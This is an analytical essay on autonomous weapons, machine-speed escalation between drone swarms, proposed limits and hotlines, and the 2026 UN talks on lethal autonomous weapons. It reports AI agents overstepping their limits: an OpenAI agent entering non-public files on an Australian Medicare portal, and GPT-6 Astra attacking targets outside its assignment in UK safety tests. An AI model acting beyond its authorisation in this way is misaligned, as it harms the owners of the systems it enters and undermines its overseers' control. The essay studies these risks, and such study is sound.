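The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models were doing better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend implied. If software can find a new way into a network in hours instead of months, an attacker can replace lost tools during a crisis, and leaders will have shorter pauses in which to think. Defenders can use similar software to find and close weaknesses sooner. That might prevent many attacks, but it would also shorten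 the life of each cyber weapon and make it more tempting to use early.

Automation has less effect on how leaders and the public distinguish a cyberattack from a bombing. As long as people decide whether to use force, they can hold back because nobody has died. That protection disappears if a government connects a cyber alarm directly to missile batteries, and it weakens if software disables so many hospitals or power stations at once that people die.

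When retaliation is automated, the restraint that comes from weighing its drawbacks has to be built into the software. A commander may decide against a counter-attack because it would expose a valuable source of intelligence or because investigators haven't yet identified the attacker. A system like MonsterMind would retaliate before anybody could raise either objection.

Software may also attack systems its owner never meant it to touch. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the figure at 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with some safeguards off, so Astra's rate may not apply to the public version. This matters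 for crisis stability because a military agent sent to spy on an ordinary network might enter a nuclear one without any commander's approval.

### An agent in an Australian government portal

AI agents under test entered real computer systems without authorisation several times in 2026. In one case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". In escalation terms, that makes the intrusion accidental, although no conflict followed.

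The Australian government didn't detect the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. That was twelve weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI said it had needed the time since August to validate and investigate the facts. The agency responsible for the portal took another five days to report the matter to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

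Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents, whether the law is adequate, and whether anyone had committed a crime. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, began a forensic investigation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the inquiry would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers also asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

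Australia had good reasons to respond calmly. Neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The agent belonged to a company from an allied country, and the company admitted responsibility before the government had to guess who was behind the intrusion. A rival state that found a similar agent in its missile-warning network during a crisis would have none of these reassurances. A channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, could deliver an explanation faster than a public mailbox, but only if the agent's owner had already noticed what it had done.

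## What could keep machine-speed escalation under control?

A flash war would need automatic responses on both sides, a combined response gain above 1 (each exchange is larger than the last), and a way for the fighting to spread to something a government would go to war over. Removing any one of these would prevent it. Proposed remedies range from settings in a weapon's software to international treaties. Since no two autonomous forces have met in a crisis, the case for each remedy rests on reasoning, simple models and experience with older weapons.

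### Limits on the weapon itself

A commander who releases a swarm can restrict where it goes, how long it operates, how much it fires and what it may fire at.

| Limit | What it interrupts | Military cost | Could an adversary check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The spread of fighting to new targets | Enemies outside the boundary are safe | Partly, by watching where the weapons go |
| Duration | Fighting that continues after leaders want to stop | The weapon may switch off when its owner needs it | Only if the limit is physical, such as a small battery |
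| Ammunition | Growth after the first few salvos | The swarm may run out first | Roughly, if it can count or examine the weapons |
| Rate of fire | The speed of an exchange, but not its growth | The swarm may lose fights at close range | No |
| Interception only | Feedback between the two forces | The enemy's launchers survive | Only if the interceptors can't hit anything else |
| Pause after a set number of exchanges | An exchange that has already begun | The swarm is exposed while it waits | Not before the pause happens |

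Physical limits are easier to check than limits in software. A drone with a range of 15 km can't reach a base 100 km away whatever software it runs, and an enemy who captured one could confirm this. If Blue wants to reassure Red as well as protect itself from accidents, it should limit the hardware where it can.

Allowing weapons to intercept but not to counter-attack does the most to stop feedback, because destroying an incoming missile gives the other side's software no attack to respond to. But the attacker can keep firing, so the defender can hold out only as long as its interceptors last. Suppose a ship has 60 interceptors, uses one for each missile, and faces a missile every ten seconds. Its government then has ten minutes to decide whether to attack the launchers. A larger stock of interceptors gives leaders more time to decide, much as earlier detection does.

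### Capping the response

The effect of a cap on retaliation depends heavily on what the cap limits. Suppose Red's swarm fires 10 shots by mistake, then answers every Blue salvo with 1.2 times as many shots. The table compares five rules that Blue could give its swarm.

| Blue's rule | Combined gain | Blue's tenth salvo |
|---|---|---|
| Return 1.2 times what it receives | 1.44 | About 320 shots |
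| The same, but never more than 15 shots at once | Falls to 1 | 15 shots |
| The same, but never more than 40 shots in total | Falls to 0 | None, since Blue stops after its third |
| The same, but each salvo is at most 80% of Blue's previous one | 0.8 | 1 or 2 shots |
| Intercept only | 0 | None |

With the cap of 15 shots per response, Blue soon answers 18 shots with 15. Blue's gain has fallen to 15/18, or about 0.83, but Red's is still 1.2, so the product is exactly 1. The exchange stops growing but continues until one side runs out of ammunition, whereas a cap on the total number of shots ends it sooner.

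The cap on the total and the shrinking cap both work even if Blue doesn't know Red's gain. If Red returned three times what it received, the exchange would be more destructive, but it would still end. Under the cap on the total, Red would have nothing left to answer once Blue had fired its 40 shots. Under the shrinking cap, Red's salvos would be three times the size of Blue's, so they would shrink as Blue's did.

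All of this assumes that Red's software is only responding to Blue's. If Red has decided to destroy the swarm, a shrinking cap helps it do so. Blue's software would have to distinguish retaliation from a deliberate offensive within seconds, and it probably couldn't. Commanders might therefore use the cap in a crisis and remove it once a war began, but Red couldn't tell whether the cap was on.

### Why a pause on one side is dangerous

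In 2010 a five-second pause steadied the E-Mini market because the exchange imposed it on every trader. A swarm that pauses alone can lose badly. Suppose each side has 100 identical drones, and each drone destroys an enemy drone every 20 seconds on average. If Blue holds its fire for five seconds and Red doesn't, Blue loses about 25 drones. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of aimed fire during the First World War, in which the difference between the squares of the two forces stays constant once both are shooting:

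$$R^2 - B^2 = 100^2 - 75^2 = 4{,}375$$

When Blue has no drones left, Red still has about 66. Without the pause, the fight would have been even.

If Red knew that Blue always paused after three exchanges, it could provoke three exchanges and then attack during the pause. Blue could guard against this by keeping the rule secret. A secret pause might still end an accidental exchange, because Red's software would have nothing to respond to, but it couldn't reassure Red's leaders beforehand.

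Blue would lose less with a conditional pause, in which its swarm left one salvo unanswered and resumed firing if another came. If Red was only retaliating, the exchange would end there, and Blue would have lost only what that salvo destroyed. Armed forces might accept this loss. Altmann and Sauer summarise an argument by supporters of autonomous weapons that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. That works if the first salvo destroys a few drones, but not if it could destroy most of the swarm, which is the situation Altmann and Sauer fear.

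### What American policy requires

The United States has put some of these limits into policy. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was meant to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and listed causes ranging from coding errors to enemy cyberattacks. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) describes the 2023 version as a set of procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow termination. Some weapons need an additional review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, according to the Department of Defense.

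These rules address accidents better than they address feedback between opposing systems. In the example of the two swarms, a review of Blue's software might reveal that it identifies objects as rockets too readily, but not how Red's software would respond. The directive also exempted cyber weapons, as CSIS noted shortly before the 2023 revision, so it would not have covered a program like MonsterMind.

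Breaking Defense reported that the revision of the Pentagon's directive clarified the review process without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to tell commanders and project managers that they could go ahead. Other governments can read the directive, but they can't easily tell how the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about this.

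The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered a new update to the directive and calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The update was due on 3 September 2026, but the latest version whose contents are public appears to date from January 2023. Gallego worries that a rushed revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

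American targeting doctrine has already moved towards less human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. Previously, a person initiated each action. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This passage is in a chapter on the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But an adversary planning for the 2030s would probably give more weight to the doctrine than to the official's statement.

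Congress may add firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries" and a central record of failures and near misses. Both would help with feedback, because testers could at least try a swarm against opponents that respond in different ways, and records of near misses could reveal a high response gain before a crisis does. But the office that would oversee the tests faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

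Written rules matter only if the people building the weapons follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, and a human on the loop can't stop a mistake if nobody is monitoring for it. These results don't establish how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than binding rules.

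Software suppliers can also set limits, although a government may not accept them. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with unprecedented coercive measures against the company.

### China's and Russia's positions

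China has supported restrictions, but only on a narrow class of weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, have no human control at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that may exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the definition wouldn't cover a swarm that returns fire in a tenth of a second, as long as it had an off switch. A ban based on this definition would rule out some very dangerous weapons but do little about the feedback problem.

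Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and has opposed a new binding treaty. It voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. It also appears to have used a drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, which is consistent with that position.

These are diplomatic positions and don't describe how China or Russia programs its weapons, so an opponent can't learn from them how a Chinese or Russian swarm would respond to an attack.

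### Rules for encounters

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, provided signals for announcing manoeuvres, and set up regular meetings to review incidents. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, perhaps building on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. This would help keep leaders from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, a mistake that is especially hard to rule out when software is responsible. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, because nobody can tell from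 the outside how autonomous a weapon is.

The main drawback is disclosure. Horowitz warns that sharing information could reveal a country's capabilities or help an adversary make its AI more reliable and therefore more effective. But a country can sometimes benefit when an adversary's software becomes more reliable. Blue is safer if Red's sensors can tell sunlight from a rocket, just as Schelling thought a country might gain by improving its enemy's warning system. Horowitz suggests starting with a modern equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These locks improve safety without making a weapon more powerful, but he concedes that it is unclear how the equivalent would work for AI.

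Requiring swarms to stay a minimum distance apart might do more to control escalation than exchanging information. Two swarms 200 metres apart and closing at 100 metres per second meet in two seconds. From 20 km apart, they would take more than three minutes. Each side could check the distance with its own sensors, without seeing the other's code, although small drones are hard to track. The rule would prevent the swarms from watching each other at close range, and it would do little about missiles, which can cover 20 km much faster.

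The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy has wider support, with 60 countries endorsing it, according to Horowitz. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it doesn't cover both sides of the rivalries that cause most concern. It may still lead allies to design weapons that they can switch off, which would be safer for everybody.

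### What a hotline can do when the fighting lasts seconds

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The channel's value for crisis stability will depend on whether it covers military systems and connects people who know what those systems are doing.

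The announcement has not slowed the development of the weapons. Five days later, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying war is changing faster than "the process to support it".

If two swarms could destroy each other in 20 seconds, a telephone call would be too slow to stop them, but an automatic signal might be fast enough. Both sides could program their weapons to hold fire when they received an authenticated code. But one side could send the code and then keep shooting, or the other side's own jamming could block the signal. Relying on the signal would also require trust, and adversaries who trusted each other that much would have less need for it.

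A hotline is more useful before and after a fight than during it. Beforehand, Red can tell Blue that an exercise is about to begin, so that Blue's commanders can move a swarm away or change its settings. Afterwards, the two governments may have minutes or hours to decide whether to extend the fighting to ships or bases. A call could matter most then, because leaders are more likely than software to turn a skirmish into a war. Blue could say that it ordered no attack, that its swarm is withdrawing, and that it will not respond to the losses. The withdrawal is the most convincing of these because Red can watch it happen.

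A crisis hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down an uncrewed Chinese balloon. The Pentagon said that it immediately requested a secure call between the two defence ministers and that China declined. The episode did not lead to fighting, but it suggests that governments may not use an existing channel when relations are worst.

### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

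Pledges of human control are meant to stop a fight between autonomous weapons from escalating to nuclear war without a human decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, but both countries have an obvious interest in keeping it.

The pledges differ in how much of the decision they cover. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing targets. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" matters because a president who remains in control may still make a disastrous choice based on an algorithm's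 false warning.

Even a firm promise of human control could leave room for dangerous automation. Horowitz describes the Soviet Perimeter system, although accounts differ about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most accounts say the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order. People would still have carried out the launch, so the Soviet Union could have claimed that humans remained in control. A useful pledge would need to cover the transfer of launch authority as well as the launch itself.

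Human control may also weaken a country's ability to retaliate if an attack kills its leaders. Horowitz expects the countries least confident in their second-strike capability to be the least willing to give up automatic systems. The pledges are therefore easiest to get from states with secure forces, where they are least needed. A country could make its rival more willing to sign by not threatening the rival's nuclear forces, and that restraint would improve stability more than the pledge itself.

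### The case for a ban

Altmann and Sauer want a binding treaty that prohibits the deployment and use of weapons that remove humans from life-and-death decisions. It would restore the delays that let people check for mistakes. The ban would apply to a military practice, not to AI or robotics in general. They point to the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which did not restrict other uses of lasers.

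They consider three alternatives and reject them all:

- A moratorium on development and deployment would buy time for research. But so much of the technology also has civilian uses that a state could easily break the agreement.
- A voluntary code of conduct could encourage more rigorous legal reviews of new weapons. It would do nothing for stability, and few states conduct such reviews or have to share the results.
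- The leading powers could agree to limit or prevent encounters between autonomous swarms and to exclude nuclear weapons as targets. Altmann and Sauer think the loss of military capability would be too great for any state that had such weapons to accept.

Altmann and Sauer's objection to the third option is puzzling, because a ban would take away even more capability. They hope that a ban's other benefits, including legal and ethical ones, would persuade governments to invest in making it work. That might explain its appeal to states without advanced weapons, but the leading military powers would still be giving up more. For crisis stability alone, the third option looks better, because it deals directly with feedback and with threats to nuclear forces, and each side could observe at least some violations. It doesn't answer the ethical objection to letting machines kill, which is an important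 part of their case.

### A recorder that anyone can inspect

Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that a ban would be hard to verify. Whether a drone is autonomous may depend on a single checkbox on an operator's screen, so counting drones or photographing them would reveal little. They suggest checking each engagement afterwards, using a recorder that Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013:

1. The weapon system saves the sensor and control data from just before an attack, along with the commands that selected and engaged the target. The state keeps this record.
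2. A separate device calculates a hash, a short code derived from the record, and stores it with the time of the attack. Altmann and Gubrud call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection.
3. If another state suspects a violation, it can ask for the record. The owner gives an encrypted copy to an international monitoring organisation.
4. Investigators calculate the hash again. If anybody has changed the record, the two codes will almost certainly differ.

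Hashing the records in a drone's glass box would protect military secrets while making the records hard to alter later. A matching hash would show that the records hadn't changed, but not that the original data were genuine or that the operator had thought about the target. The recorded times would at least show if an operator had approved 50 attacks in a minute. The glass box might also be destroyed with the drone, and the hash would be lost unless the drone had already sent it elsewhere. Sending it would require the radio link that autonomous weapons are supposed to do without.

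More importantly, the glass box can prove a violation only after the attack. It might deter a government that expected to face an inquiry, but probably not one that thought it was about to lose a war. It could still help to control escalation if its owner volunteered the evidence. Blue could use the record to support its claim that software had mistaken sunlight for a rocket, although it would have to reveal something about its sensors. The Senate draft would require American systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. A treaty would add the independent hash and the duty to hand over the record.

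### The case for keeping the option

When Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017, 19 governments had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, while Israel and the United States were the main defenders of the weapons' possible military benefits. A government that gave up the weapons' speed, lower cost and resistance to jamming would be at a disadvantage against any rival that cheated or never signed.

Some arguments against a ban also concern stability. If both sides kept remotely controlled drones that a simple software setting could make autonomous, each might fear in a crisis that the other had already switched it on. A side that had obeyed the treaty would be less prepared for an autonomous attack and might feel more pressure to strike first. A ban could also remove defences that make surprise attacks less rewarding. A navy whose ships can stop a sudden salvo of missiles has less reason to attack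 the launchers in advance.

States would fear hidden settings even without a ban, because armed forces wouldn't publish the settings of legal autonomous weapons. A ban would make it harder to train openly with such weapons, so a state that cheated would have to rely on software it had hardly used. That might discourage cheating, or it might make the first use more accident-prone. We don't know which effect would be larger. CCW members are due to consider their next steps in November 2026, but they can't answer this question by looking at past treaties on weapons that inspectors could count.

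Governments have more room to agree on defences. In their proposal, Altmann and Gubrud discuss exceptions for systems that stop incoming missiles, which would meet the objection about ships. These exceptions would not satisfy governments that want autonomous weapons for attack, and those weapons are the most likely to make an opponent fear a first strike.

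## Why has crisis stability received so little attention?

The complaint that crisis stability gets too little attention dates from 2017 and 2018. Altmann and Sauer wrote that the fast-growing literature on autonomous weapons had, with a few exceptions, given "comparably little systematic attention" to peace and strategic stability. Leys wrote a year later that scholars had largely failed to explore the strategic consequences, especially in crises. All three made the point briefly, as a reason for writing their articles, and authors often cite a gap to justify filling it.

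### Is the subject still neglected?

Researchers neglect crisis stability less than they once did. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills*, RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's drone war games all appeared between 2019 and 2022. In 2026, Horowitz returned to the subject, and Payne and, separately, Jensen and colleagues tested how language models handle nuclear crises.

However, most of the 2026 work concerns nuclear forces or models that advise leaders. Payne's models responded to each other directly, but they acted as national leaders rather than as weapons. RAND's game comes closest to a clash between conventional autonomous forces, but Wong and colleagues called it exploratory. A few prominent studies can't show how much has been written on the subject, but they suggest that the remaining gap is narrow and concerns how two hostile automated forces would react to each other below the nuclear level.

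Diplomacy provides a clearer test, because governments have to put what they agree on into writing.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

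The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a week later at a preparatory meeting. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a definition of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. He did not mention escalation, stability or encounters between opposing systems, so these were probably not main themes of the elements, though his summary might have left out a minor provision on them.

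An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has the same emphasis and contains nothing about escalation, stability or interacting systems. The expert group was working from it in December 2025, but negotiators revised it several times before September, so its wording differs from that of the adopted elements. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that they can deactivate the weapons in time. These measures would also help to control escalation, since a commander could use the same restrictions to stop a fight between swarms from spreading. But the measures are meant to keep attacks lawful, and the draft doesn't specify how tight the restrictions should be.

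Suppose two drone swarms fight at sea with no civilians nearby. Each drone attacks a military target, and both swarms stay within their set area and time limits. Every attack could be lawful, yet the fight might still convince both governments that a war had started.

Late changes made the text less useful for crisis stability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version dropped references to predictability and reliability, which matter for judging how a swarm will react under fire. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. International law includes the UN Charter's rules on when a state may use force, which are more relevant to a crisis than humanitarian law's rules on how to fight once a conflict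 has begun.

Even supporters of predictability mostly wanted it for legal reasons. In a United Nations transcript of the experts' last session, one delegation says a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its effects comply with the law.

### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

The UN General Assembly has paid slightly more attention to stability. The preamble to its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, expressed concern about international stability, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, but the resolution's main request was for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later, a second resolution, 79/62, set up informal talks in New York. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing about the Geneva expert group, describes a mandate to bring in legal, military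 and technological expertise, which could include specialists in crises but doesn't specifically call for them.

In autumn 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted by Anews, said 163 states supported this call. That is more states than belong to the CCW. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it can't force objecting states to negotiate.

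Opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons prevailed at the CCW's Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 after an all-night session. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the same three opponents and adds that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

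Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, does not list Israel among the opponents. It reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Opponents of binding rules had stated their position before the conference. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Governments argued about how strong the rules should be but hardly at all about whether they should cover fights between machines, and none of the accounts of the conference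 mentions a dispute over escalation or stability.

### A forum built on the law of war

The CCW's purpose is the best-supported explanation for this omission. The 2023 mandate required the experts to work within the Convention's objectives. The United Kingdom praised the CCW in September for basing the discussions on humanitarian law. Russia, which sees no convincing case for new restrictions, also argued in humanitarian terms, claiming that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit.

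Lawyers applying humanitarian law mostly judge attacks one at a time. They ask whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken precautions. The legal reviews recommended in the December draft would likewise examine one state's weapon. But crisis stability depends on how each side's attacks lead to attacks by the other and on what each government expects the other to do next, and a lawyer could approve every attack in an exchange without considering either.

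The events around the talks also paid little attention to escalation. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists side events on subjects including procurement, human control and investors, but none on escalation. The UN's disarmament research institute also held four workshops where delegates discussed realistic combat scenarios and answered questions about humanitarian law. The organisers could have used the same scenarios to ask how the enemy's forces would react.

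But governments chose the CCW as the forum for autonomous weapons, and they can discuss stability elsewhere. Biden and Xi did so when they agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Russia told the September meeting that taking autonomous weapons to other international forums would be counterproductive. Some governments may like the CCW because it keeps their strategic forces off the agenda, but that is conjecture. The CCW's mandate also can't explain why scholars neglected the subject, since they are free to ignore it.

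### Campaigns centred on civilians

Campaigners have also concentrated on humanitarian harm. Before the Review Conference, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the loss of accountability. It mentioned security concerns and geopolitical instability only in general terms.

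This affects the rules that campaigners and humanitarian organisations propose. The ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Two swarms that fired only at each other would comply with both rules. Leys cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who expected armed forces to use autonomous weapons first in anti-submarine warfare, air combat and other settings with few civilian targets. If he was right, the proposed rules would have the least effect where opposing autonomous forces are most likely to meet. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show, though, that the use of such weapons has not been confined to places with few civilians.

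It is harder to show that the focus on civilians has pushed stability aside. Altmann and Sauer want a ban and also wrote one of the main articles on stability, so the same people can care about both. Campaigners may simply use the arguments that persuade the public. Altmann and Sauer cite a poll in which most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, 40 per cent of them "strongly", and they think this reflects humanitarian concern. But the poll doesn't show how people would respond to an argument about crisis stability.

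### Definitions, secrecy and the lack of a case

Disputes over definitions took up a lot of time. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) lists changes in the December draft, which replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life", and restored "identify" alongside "select and engage". The experts had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, and they were still settling the definition on the last day.

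According to a United Nations transcript from that day, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a category, but he distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation that personnel have identified. A swarm ordered to shoot at anything that attacked it would therefore count as autonomous, while one that a commander sent against a specific enemy swarm might not, even though either could take part in a flash war.

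The shortage of time is a weak explanation for leaving stability out, because the December draft covered data bias, staff training and the design of operators' screens. Leys suggests that vague definitions also do harm by leading people to fall back on science fiction. He complains that nearly every non-technical article refers to it or carries a picture of a menacing robot. A picture of a lone robot does little to illustrate how two forces react to each other. No one knows whether such pictures have influenced research or diplomacy.

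Secrecy has made the subject harder to study, but it explains the poor quality of the evidence better than it explains the lack of interest. Leys notes that much of the most advanced research is classified, and Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Without access to the response rules, outsiders can't measure anyone's response gain. But nuclear war plans were secret too, and Schelling still worked out how fear of a surprise attack could grow.

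The lack of a recorded case is a similar obstacle. Leys asks how anyone can research something that hasn't happened, and answers that educated guesses are less risky than waiting until the weapons are fully developed. Cold War strategists also studied a kind of war that had never taken place, but they could learn what the weapons could do from Hiroshima and hundreds of nuclear tests. Humanitarian campaigners can point to people who have died, which probably helps them get attention, though there is no direct evidence of how much.

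### Confidence in human control

A government that expects its commanders to stay in control has little reason to worry about a flash war. Officials often promise human control, sometimes alongside claims that seem to contradict that promise. Altmann and Sauer quote the British defence ministry's description of Taranis, an experimental combat drone, as "fully autonomous" and able to defend itself against enemy aircraft with "almost no need for operator input". The ministry also said its weapons would always be under human control.

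Türkiye's statement in September shows how both claims could be true. It said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant, direct control over a weapon. It also said that the text would still allow autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection starts the fight in Altmann and Sauer's story of the two swarms. If self-protection includes returning fire, which Türkiye did not specify, two governments could each honestly claim to control swarms that were escalating against each other.

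Officials may not believe what their governments tell each other about human control in these statements. Even if they do, that belief may not be why they have left escalation out of the talks. Some may have thought about the danger and decided to handle it privately, through their own weapons tests and rules of engagement.

### Could the neglect be reasonable?

Diplomats may be right to focus on issues other than crisis stability. No flash war has happened, and one would require several unlikely conditions at once, while autonomous weapons already appear to be killing civilians. Armed forces also have their own reasons to avoid losing control of a battle. If the risk is tiny, a treaty that protects civilians but leaves out escalation might be a sensible compromise.

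Nobody knows how small the risk is. Suppose a flash war would kill a million people. The expected toll is one death a year if the annual chance of such a war is one in a million, and a thousand deaths a year if it is one in a thousand. These figures are invented, but no existing evidence could show which probability is closer to the truth.

Governments also show little sign of having weighed the risk in reaching their position. In the September discussion, Russia, the United Kingdom and China didn't mention escalation, even to dismiss it. Austria said that autonomous weapons had a "fundamental impact on peace and security" but didn't explain what it was.

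Even if the risk were small, that would be a better reason to leave escalation out of a treaty than to not study it. A new provision in Geneva needs the consent of 128 states and might delay protections for civilians. Studying escalation can take much less effort, as Lin-Greenberg needed only 28 people to run his seven war games.
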